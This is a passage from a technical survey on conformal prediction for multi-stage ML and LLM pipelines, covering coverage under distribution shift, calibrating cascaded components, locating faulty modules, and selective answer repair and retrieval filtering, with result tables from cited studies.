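Another option is to assume that similar inputs have similar answers and calibrate on each input's neighbours. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives the rate at which such a method's coverage error shrinks as roughly (1/n)^(s/(2s+d)), where n is the number of calibration cases, d is how many numbers describe each input, and s is the smoothness level. With s = 1 and d = 10, the exponent is 1/12, so halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data. The method is practical for inputs made up of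 a few measurements, but not for whole sentences.

Group guarantees also protect against one kind of change, a shift in the mix of groups. If coverage is at least 90% on headlines and at least 90% on articles, it is at least 90% on any mixture of the two, so the guarantee still holds if headlines rise from 8% to 30%. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends this to guarantee coverage under every change in a class that the engineer specifies. The engineer has to guess the class correctly, though, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that it is usually unknown. It also found that the 2023 method's sets were much larger than necessary in practice.

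### Inputs that change after calibration

When the inputs within a group change, actual coverage can be far from the stated coverage. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, calibrated an image classifier for 90% coverage on clean photographs and tested it on damaged ones. They used severity levels 3 and 5 of ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to photographs of 1,000 classes of objects. The table gives five of their 30 results. Its last column is coverage divided by the share of sets that are not empty.

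| Damage and severity | Coverage | Labels per set | Empty sets | Coverage among non-empty sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness, 3 | 84.1% | 1.35 | 6.3% | 90% |
| Contrast, 3 | 60.0% | 1.30 | 17.1% | 72% |
| Elastic distortion, 5 | 26.4% | 1.42 | 16.4% | 32% |
| Gaussian noise, 5 | 9.6% | 0.64 | 54.5% | 21% |
| Contrast, 5 | 5.3% | 0.32 | 75.7% | 22% |

A set is empty when no label is probable enough to pass the threshold. An operator can count empty sets without knowing the right answers, so a jump to 75.7% is an obvious warning. Under the strongest contrast damage, the non-empty sets held about 1.3 labels each, close to the average of 1.2 on clean photographs, but 78% of them lacked the right label. Elastic distortion cut coverage to 26.4%, but its sets were slightly larger than those for clean photographs and relatively few were empty, so monitoring set size alone would not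 have revealed the problem.

Octadion and colleagues rightly treat this as a stress test, because clean and damaged photographs are not exchangeable and so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. Coverage doesn't always fall in such cases. Kotte's pipeline, calibrated on news, accepted every tweet because its threshold was loose and its score measured only confidence.

### Weighted and adaptive thresholds

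Two families of methods try to make the stated figure true again. Weighted conformal prediction counts some calibration cases more than others, so that the calibration data resemble the new inputs. Each case gets the weight

how common its input is now / how common it was during calibration.

The threshold is then the lowest score for which the cases scoring at or below it make up at least 1−α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new input, whose score is unknown and is treated as infinite.

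When headlines rise from 8% to 30%, each headline in the calibration data gets a weight of 0.30/0.08 = 3.75 and each article a weight of 0.70/0.92 = 0.76. If the right answers for headlines are still among the candidates but have the worst scores, the threshold has to rise until it covers all the articles, which carry 70% of the weight, and two thirds of the headlines, for a total of 90%. If the right answers for headlines are missing from the candidates, the system returns every candidate and coverage stays at 70%.

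To calculate the weights, an engineer can estimate how the inputs have changed from a sample of new inputs without reference answers. The old data must contain inputs like the new ones, because weighting clean photographs cannot make them resemble photographs with almost no contrast. The method also assumes that, for a given input, the probability of each answer being right has not changed. A related version handles changes in how common each class is, such as when flu season brings more flu patients. It requires the new class frequencies instead.

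Adaptive conformal inference needs no description of the change. It checks after each case whether the set contained the right answer and adjusts the miss rate it uses:

new α_t = old α_t + γ × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the set missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one set in ten misses, so coverage approaches 90% in the long run however the inputs change.

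The method has to learn the right answer soon after each prediction, which is realistic for tomorrow's share price but not for a million news sentences that nobody will check. It also reacts with a delay. If the miss rate jumps to 30%, α_t falls by about 0.002 per case and takes around 50 cases to go from 0.1 to zero, when the system returns every candidate. The long-run guarantee holds only if this full set always contains the right answer. If upstream components leave the answer out for 30% of inputs, α_t keeps falling and coverage never recovers.

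Both families change only the threshold. Raising it can add Charlotte Reed to the linking program's set and make the coverage figure accurate again. But the city is still listed first, so a later component that takes the top entry makes the same mistake.

### Later components calibrated on clean inputs

A pipeline can have this problem from its first day, even if nothing in the outside world changes. Teams often develop components separately and calibrate a later component on error-free inputs. In use, that component receives the earlier component's actual output, including its errors.

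*Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes two consequences of errors in an earlier component. First, the later component receives inputs unlike those used for calibration. Second, the right answer for a wrong input may be the wrong answer for the whole system. For example, "city" is the right type for the database entry for Charlotte, North Carolina, so calibration on clean entries counts it as a success, but it is the wrong type for the sentence about the committee member. The pipeline can therefore fail even if the type classifier is right about every entry it receives.

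They tested this on a simulated system and on one that works with photographs of building interiors. In the second system, one model estimates the distance to each point in a photograph, and another uses two of these depth maps to predict how much the two views overlap. The overlap model was trained on correct depth maps. All the methods in the table aim for 90% coverage.

| Calibration method | Simulated system, coverage | Interiors, coverage | Interiors, average interval width |
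| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted, later model only | 74.6% | 27.5% | 0.33 |
| Adaptive, later model only | 71.1% | 19.6% | 0.30 |
| Whole system | 89.8% | 90.9% | 1.14 |
| Sum of the two models' errors | 99.7% | 99.6% | 1.50 |
| The same sum within clusters | 94.5% | 90.8% | 1.22 |

Weighting failed because it corrects only for the unusual depth maps. It assumes that a given depth map still goes with the same overlap, which is false when the map is wrong. The test of the adaptive method was unfair because the method received feedback on correct depth maps, which didn't reflect the whole system's error. With the system's true overlaps as feedback, it could have widened its intervals.

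Calibrating the whole system works because the scores then include errors from both models. Kotte's method does the same for a pipeline's joint acceptance event. But the whole-system interval for the interiors is almost useless. Overlap normally ranges from 0 to 1, so an interval 1.14 wide around a prediction near the middle of that range contains every possible value. The narrow intervals in the first two rows looked far more informative but missed the true value most of the time.

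Calibrating the whole system takes photographs with known overlaps, and a team may have only separate test data for each model. Gong and colleagues therefore bound the total error with two parts that it can measure separately:

total error ≤ change in the prediction caused by the wrong depth map + error of the later model on the correct depth map.

They then split the permitted miss rate between the two parts, much as in the Bonferroni correction, and add the two thresholds. This is safe but makes the intervals wider than necessary, as the 99.6% coverage shows. To narrow them, they group similar depth maps and repeat the calculation within each cluster of about ten cases. Their formula needs at least 19 cases of each kind to give a finite interval at 90%. The reported widths are finite, so they apparently used a looser rule in the experiments, and the 90.8% coverage they measured is not guaranteed.

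*Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (2026) shows that when two robot modules each report their own uncertainty correctly, the combined uncertainty also depends on how their errors are related. Suppose the final error is the sum of two bell-shaped errors with equal spread. A 90% interval that assumes they are independent covers only about 76% of cases if the errors are always identical, and all cases if they always cancel. The paper recommends passing on information about how the errors are related, using cautious bounds, or calibrating the combined system and checking it again when conditions change.

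*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows that multiplying the confidences of a multi-step language-model agent's steps can give a miscalibrated confidence for the whole run, even when each step is calibrated. Ten independent steps that each have a 95% chance of success give a 60% chance for the whole run. If successes tend to come together, the true success rate is higher than the product of the steps' success rates. Such dependence alone therefore can't explain a product of stated confidences that is far too optimistic, and the engineer should check the confidences themselves.

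A later component may also use upstream confidence as an input. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), one agent passes its answer and confidence to a second agent, which uses the confidence to decide whether to search for more information. Replacing the real confidence with random numbers made the second agent's answers less accurate and its stated confidence less reliable. In this setup, an accurate upstream probability does improve the final answer, because it affects whether the second agent searches.

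*Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2025) builds most directly on Gong and colleagues, whose intervals Zhang and colleagues found consistently too cautious. They also split the error into an upstream and a downstream part, but then try many weightings of the two and keep only those that pass a statistical test of coverage on separate calibration cases. As new results arrive, the method gives more weight to whichever part has caused larger errors. It therefore needs the correct intermediate values as well as the final answers.

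Zhang and colleagues tested their method on used-car prices in the United States, which rose steeply after the pandemic disrupted supply chains in 2020. One stage forecast economic indicators six months ahead, and the next turned them into prices. The method kept its coverage better than the adaptive methods during the disruption, but its intervals were wider, averaging 19.0 compared with 15.7 for adaptive conformal inference. It had little advantage when a change affected the whole pipeline at once. If no weighting passes the test, the method returns no interval, which Zhang and colleagues intend as a sign that the models need retraining.

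## Finding the faulty component and repairing the output

To correct a wrong output, and not just its confidence score, an engineer has to find the component that made the mistake and then give the system information or computation it lacked.

### Replacing one component at a time

The most direct way to find the faulty component is to replace one component's outputs on test sentences with hand-checked ones, rerun the rest of the pipeline and count how many more final outputs are right. This simulates a perfect component, which gives the right output for whatever input it receives.

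Suppose the pipeline gets both the entry and the type right for 700 of 1,000 sentences. Of the 300 failures, 120 come from the name finder alone, 80 from the linking program alone and 60 from the type classifier alone. The other 40 have two faults. The name finder tags a committee member as a place, and the linking program would pick Charlotte Brown instead of Charlotte Reed even if the tag were right.

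| Perfect components | Right outputs | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 700 | |
| Name finder | 820 | 120 |
| Linking program | 780 | 80 |
| Type classifier | 760 | 60 |
| Name finder and linking program | 940 | 240 |
| All three | 1,000 | 300 |

The three separate gains add up to 260, so testing components one at a time misses the 40 sentences with two faults. Perfecting both the name finder and the linking program gains 240 sentences, 40 more than the sum of their separate gains (120 + 80). This interaction also affects the order of work, because a perfect linking program would correct 80 more sentences today but 120 more once the name finder is perfect.

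A common shortcut is to overwrite the linking program's output with the reference entry, Charlotte Reed. This also corrects the name finder's mistakes, so the gain is 240. The linking program then looks like the worst component, although improving it alone can gain at most 80.

If giving a component's successor the correct input doesn't improve the final result, the component may still be faulty, because a later component may fail to use the improvement. In *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, Alzahrani (2026) tested an agent that divides money among ten assets in a simulated market. One component guesses whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis, and another uses the guess to generate scenarios for an optimiser. Giving the scenario generator the true market state changed the agent's Sharpe ratio (its average return divided by volatility) by only 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.15. But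 the generator reproduced only 29% of the true difference in average returns between rising and crisis markets, so little of the benefit of a better guess could reach the optimiser. Replacing the generator's scenarios with ones drawn from clean market history raised the ratio by 0.68. Alzahrani therefore calls the generator a bottleneck and the verdict on the guessing component "unresolved".

The test measures how much a perfect component would help, but a realistic repair to that component can increase failures. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) studied a customer-service agent with four language-model modules, which rewrite the request, plan, choose a tool and write the reply. Replacing the tool chooser's output with a stronger model's reduced an index of failure the most, by 1.02 points, compared with 0.36 for the request rewriter. But adding five examples of corrected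 mistakes to the tool chooser's prompt raised the index by 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.68 for Qwen3-32B. The same kind of patch in the request rewriter lowered it by 0.19 and 0.66, although these improvements weren't statistically significant on their own.

Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules adapt to the usual errors of earlier ones, so correcting those errors disrupts them. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from only three agents. The shortcut described above may explain part of the puzzle, since overwriting the tool choice also cancels mistakes in the rewriting and the plan. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), an early study in which people stood in for perfect components, suggests a more realistic test of inserting only some of the corrections and measuring how much of the gain remains.

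### Splitting a forecast's error between two stages

If the final output is a number, an engineer can estimate each stage's share of the error from ordinary records, provided they include the correct intermediate values. Zhang and colleagues, whose used-car forecasts appeared in the previous section, do this as follows. Let x be the correct intermediate value, x̂ the upstream model's estimate of it, f the downstream model and y the right final answer. Then

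- total error: R = |y − f(x̂)|
- downstream error: R₂ = |y − f(x)|
- upstream error: ΔR₁ = |R₂ − R|

Suppose the true price is 200. The downstream model predicts 190 from the correct economic indicators and 170 from the forecast indicators. The total error is 30, the downstream error is 10 and the upstream error is 20. The total cannot exceed the sum of the other two, because R ≤ R₂ + |R − R₂|.

The split can overlook upstream mistakes because ΔR₁ measures only how much they change the size of the final error. If the downstream model had predicted 210 from the forecast indicators, both errors would be 10 and the upstream error would be zero, even though the wrong indicators moved the prediction by 20.

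As in Gong and colleagues' method, the interval is the forecast plus or minus the sum of two thresholds, one for each error. If new errors exceed these thresholds with probabilities of at most α₁ and α₂, coverage is at least 1 − α₁ − α₂ for exchangeable cases. If the calibration cases are independent, the weighted version has a guarantee that holds for most but not all calibration sets.

Neither guarantee applies after the data change, so Zhang and colleagues measured coverage in simulations that made one stage noisier. The target coverage was 90%. The table gives the average interval width in brackets, and its last column shows results for Gong and colleagues' more cautious method.

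| Stage that changed | Ordinary split conformal | Weighted stage-wise intervals | Gong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upstream, gradually | 72.8% (2.37) | 84.2% (2.99) | 92.3% (3.91) |
| Upstream, rapidly | 69.1% (2.95) | 80.4% (3.97) | 91.9% (5.92) |
| Downstream, gradually | 87.0% (2.01) | 93.1% (2.43) | 97.8% (3.16) |
| Downstream, rapidly | 84.2% (2.10) | 89.8% (2.49) | 97.6% (4.37) |

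After upstream changes, the stage-wise intervals lost less coverage than the ordinary ones, but only the widest intervals reached 90%. When the method was set to be more sensitive to upstream errors, it returned no interval after the rapid upstream change.

These intervals do not change the forecast. The diagnosis is more useful because it shows which model to retrain. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues changed how the intermediate value depends on the input. Retraining only the upstream model narrowed the intervals by 24.6, and retraining both models narrowed them by 25.3. Retraining also improves the forecasts, because the upstream model learns from data collected after the change.

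### What can change a wrong output

Retraining is one of several ways to correct an output, and each brings in something different.

| Change | What enters the system | Why it may still fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A better upstream model | Knowledge from more training, or more computation per input | The model may lack the same facts |
| More or more varied candidates | Further samples, or answers to a reworded question | None may be right, or a later component may not pick the right one |
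| A new search | Documents that the first search missed | The new query may repeat the first mistake |
| The original input | Details that earlier components dropped | The later component may misread them too |
| An independent check | Evidence obtained without the first answer, such as an attendance list | The evidence may share the cause of the error |
| A person | Outside knowledge and a fresh reading | The person may trust the system's answer |

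In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much access to the original input helps later steps recover from an early error. Their pipeline solves mathematical word problems in four steps: extracting the facts, setting up the calculation, computing the answer and formatting it. Normally each step after the first sees only the previous step's message. Bu and colleagues planted a false intermediate result and a wrong answer in the first step's message, then ran the other three steps with and without the original problem. They tested four small models, with reasoning modes off, on 120 problems.

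| Model | One direct call | Pipeline, no fault | Pipeline with fault | With fault, later steps see the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 57% | 21% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 69% | 20% | 58% |
| Phi-4 | 78% | 83% | 19% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 20% | 13% | 37% |

Restoring the problem to the later steps raised accuracy by 23 to 39 points. The gain came from the problem's content rather than the longer prompt, since Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell to 19% when Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the problem with a blank. Giving the problem only to the step that received the planted message was enough for most of the gain. It raised this model's accuracy from 21% to 53% and added about 60 tokens per problem.

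The later steps seem to solve the problem again instead of correcting the planted message. When Bu and colleagues replaced that message with an uninformative line, accuracy didn't change detectably for the Qwen models and rose by 21 points for Phi-4 and 13 for Llama. An engineer could also drop the pipeline, since a single direct call outperformed the fault-free pipeline for three of the four models.

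Checking works only if the checker has something to compare the answer with. Bu and colleagues added an inspector agent, which changed none of the Qwen models' answers when it saw only the other agents' messages. When it could also see the problem, accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher than when it saw only the messages, depending on the model. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a coordinator that assigns work to several agents may keep a search error from spreading beyond one of them by comparing their results with independent evidence. If it passes one false premise to all of them, however, they will all build on it.

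### Repair as a bet

A repair step can also damage answers that were right. Suppose it fixes a share r of the wrong outputs it receives and damages a share d of the right ones. For an output with error probability p, the probability of gaining a right answer is p × r, and the probability of losing one is (1 − p) × d. Repair raises expected accuracy when

p × r > (1 − p) × d, or p > d/(r + d).

If a repair step fixes a wrong output with probability r and damages a right one with probability d, repairing an output raises expected accuracy only when its probability of being wrong exceeds d/(r + d). This cutoff is about 14% when r = 0.30 and d = 0.05, and 50% when both are 0.10. If 700 of 1,000 outputs are right and both rates are 0.10, repairing every output fixes 30 and damages 70, so accuracy falls from 70% to 66%.

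Calibrated probabilities can help an engineer decide which outputs to repair. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 outputs have an error probability of 60% and the other 750 have one of 20%, so each group contains 150 wrong outputs. With r = d = 0.10, the engineer repairs only the first group, which fixes 15 outputs, damages 10, and raises accuracy from 70% to 70.5%. If the system instead gave every output an error probability of 30%, which is also calibrated, the engineer would repair none and accuracy would stay at 70%.

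The error probability is valuable only because a repair step can use it, and miscalibration can keep a good repair step from being used where it would help. With r = 0.30 and d = 0.05, both groups are above the cutoff, and repairing everything fixes 90 outputs and damages 35, for an accuracy of 75.5%. If the system wrongly puts the larger group's error probability at 10%, which is below the cutoff, the engineer leaves those 750 outputs alone and accuracy reaches only 74%.

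The cutoff assumes that r and d are the same for all outputs. The outputs most likely to be wrong may also be the hardest to fix, so an engineer should measure both rates on outputs near the cutoff as well as overall.

A good test can remove most of the risk of attempting a repair. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (2026) describes an industrial system in which AI agents write programs that move data between business applications. The system sends each genuine error back to the step that produced it, for at most five rounds. It then tests the program by running it, and attempts a repair if the test fails. It keeps the repair only if the test then passes, and otherwise restores the earlier version. If the test is always right, d is zero and the only drawback of an attempt is the time it takes. The test therefore has to be strict. This one records the data at chosen points so that a run that finishes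 with no data doesn't count as a success.

### Calibrated answer repair

Few questions come with such a test. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the cutoff to questions about company finances, where a model often finds a real number but assigns it to the wrong year, company or unit. In one example, spending rises from $1,142 million to $1,284 million, and the draft correctly gives an increase of 12.4%. Given a general instruction to check and revise the answer, the model divides by the later figure and changes the answer to 11.1%.

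Their method, Calibrated Answer Repair, scores each answer against a list of facts that it has to state correctly.

1. On calibration questions, the system repairs every draft. Guo and colleagues measure which share of the missing or wrong facts it recovers and which share of the right ones it damages, and these two rates give the cutoff.
2. For a new question, the model compares the draft with the evidence and answers yes or no for each of five kinds of error. A small regression model turns these answers and features of the text into an estimate of the share of facts that are missing or wrong.
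3. If the estimate is below the cutoff, the system returns the draft unchanged.
4. Otherwise, it tells the model what to check and where to look, and allows only a short addition or the replacement of at most a fifth of the draft.

The table shows the rates from the calibration questions, averaged over three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters.

| Questions | Missing or wrong facts recovered | Right facts damaged | Cutoff | Drafts sent to repair |
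| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FinRank | 14.2% | 9.5% | 40% | 62.7% |
| Fin-RATE | 11.5% | 8.9% | 44% | 55.4% |
| FinQA | 6.8% | 8.1% | 54% | 44.1% |

On the test questions, the full method recovered 14.6% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 2.1% of the right ones. One general round of checking and revising recovered 8.1% and damaged 6.7%. If 30% of the facts in a set of drafts are missing or wrong, these rates imply a gain of about 2.9 percentage points for the full method and a loss of 2.3 for the general check. On the benchmarks, the full method raised accuracy over the drafts by 2.7 to 5.9 points, depending on the model and the questions, while the general check slightly lowered accuracy on FinQA with all three models. The scoring compares the final answers with the references and gives no credit for caution, so these gains reflect more right answers.

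The calibrated estimate accounts for only part of the gain. Selective repair raised the share of correct facts by 0.8 to 1.5 points compared with repairing every draft. The estimates are also rough, and their correlation with the true share of missing or wrong facts is 0.51. Guo and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time in two settings, and in both, accuracy fell most when they let the model rewrite the whole answer. On FinQA with the largest model, accuracy fell 4.0 points with this change, 2.7 when they removed the directions on where to look, and 2.4 when they repaired every draft.

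The recovery rates appear inconsistent. Repairing some of the drafts can't recover more facts than repairing all of them in the same way, but the full method, which repairs only some, recovered 14.6%, and the rates in the table average 10.8%. The calibration runs probably made the repair look less effective than it is in the finished version, because they assigned checks at random and included unlimited rewriting. If so, the cutoffs are too high, and the system may skip some drafts it could improve.

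### Searching again

Editing an answer can't supply missing evidence, but another search might. In their agentic study, Rehman and Yeh let the language model choose whether to search again, with at most three searches per question. They didn't run the same models with a fixed search procedure, so the results can't show whether adaptive retrieval made the answers more accurate.

They do show how conformal filtering affected the answers afterwards. The table gives results at a 95% target for five of the six model and question-set pairs. The last column is the product of the two before it.

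| Model and questions | Fully supported, unfiltered | Answers with content after filtering | Fully supported among these | Fully supported answers per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81.4% | 36.5% | 95.2% | 35 |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85.3% | 51.2% | 95.6% | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 70.9% | 38.7% | 93.3% | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8% | 60.2% | 94.6% | 57 |
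| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 64.8% | 21.0% | 91.5% | 19 |

For GPT-6 Luna on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, filtering raised the reported reliability from 81% to 95% but cut the number of fully supported answers from 81 to 35 per 100 questions. With a looser filter, set to an 80% target, Llama gave about as many fully supported answers as it did without a filter. The filter removed every claim from some good answers, but it made up for those losses because deleting a false claim from other answers sometimes left them fully supported.

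Adaptive retrieval can also let an earlier mistake raise the filter's scores for the claims that follow from it. The system scores a claim partly by how well a passage matches the query that found it, and the model writes the queries after the first search. If the model searches for the city of Charlotte when the question is about Charlotte Reed, passages about the city match the query well, and claims based on them can get high scores.

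### Calibrating the search itself

Conformal methods can also filter retrieved passages before the model writes an answer. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (*Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, 2025) split the retrieved documents into snippets of about 500 characters and score each one for relevance to the question. They set the threshold using calibration snippets that a language model labelled as relevant, so that a relevant retrieved snippet is kept with probability at least 1−α. The guarantee doesn't cover relevant text that the search missed.

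On a collection of news questions, the unfiltered system scored 0.69 on a measure that compares each answer with a list of facts written by people. With a 95% target and text scored by similarity, the filter removed 22% of the text and the answer score rose to 0.72. With an 80% target, it removed 53% and the answer score was 0.68, which is not a significant change. The answers improved slightly at 95% without any new information because the model had less irrelevant text to read.

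Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, apply a similar threshold to the ten best passages from a keyword search. They state that a passage above the threshold comes from the right source with a probability of about 1−α, but their calibration supports only the claim that a passage from the right source, if it is among the ten, passes the threshold with about that probability. Suppose the searches return 100 passages, 10 of them from the right source, and the threshold accepts 9 of those 10 and 45 of the other 90. It has kept 90% of the right passages, but only 9 of the 54 it accepts, or 17%, are right.

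The effect on the answers depended on the search. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a target of 90%, the share of answers that a judge model accepted rose from 53.0% to 59.5% on questions written by experts. It fell on two sets of financial questions, from 59.7% to 49.5% on FinQA and from 65.3% to 49.7% on TAT-QA. Geissler and colleagues found that the search often failed to rank the right passages among the ten on these two sets. The calibration scores come only from right passages that the search found, so they don't represent the questions on which it found none.

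The filter hurt results on TAT-QA by removing all the evidence for 38.6% of the questions. It kept at least one passage for 61.4% of the questions and, on average, 61.4% of the passages, which is possible only if it kept either all ten passages or none for each question. Before using such a filter, an engineer can measure the share of questions left with no passages, without needing reference answers. If that share is well above 10% at a 90% target, improving the search should come before adjusting the threshold.
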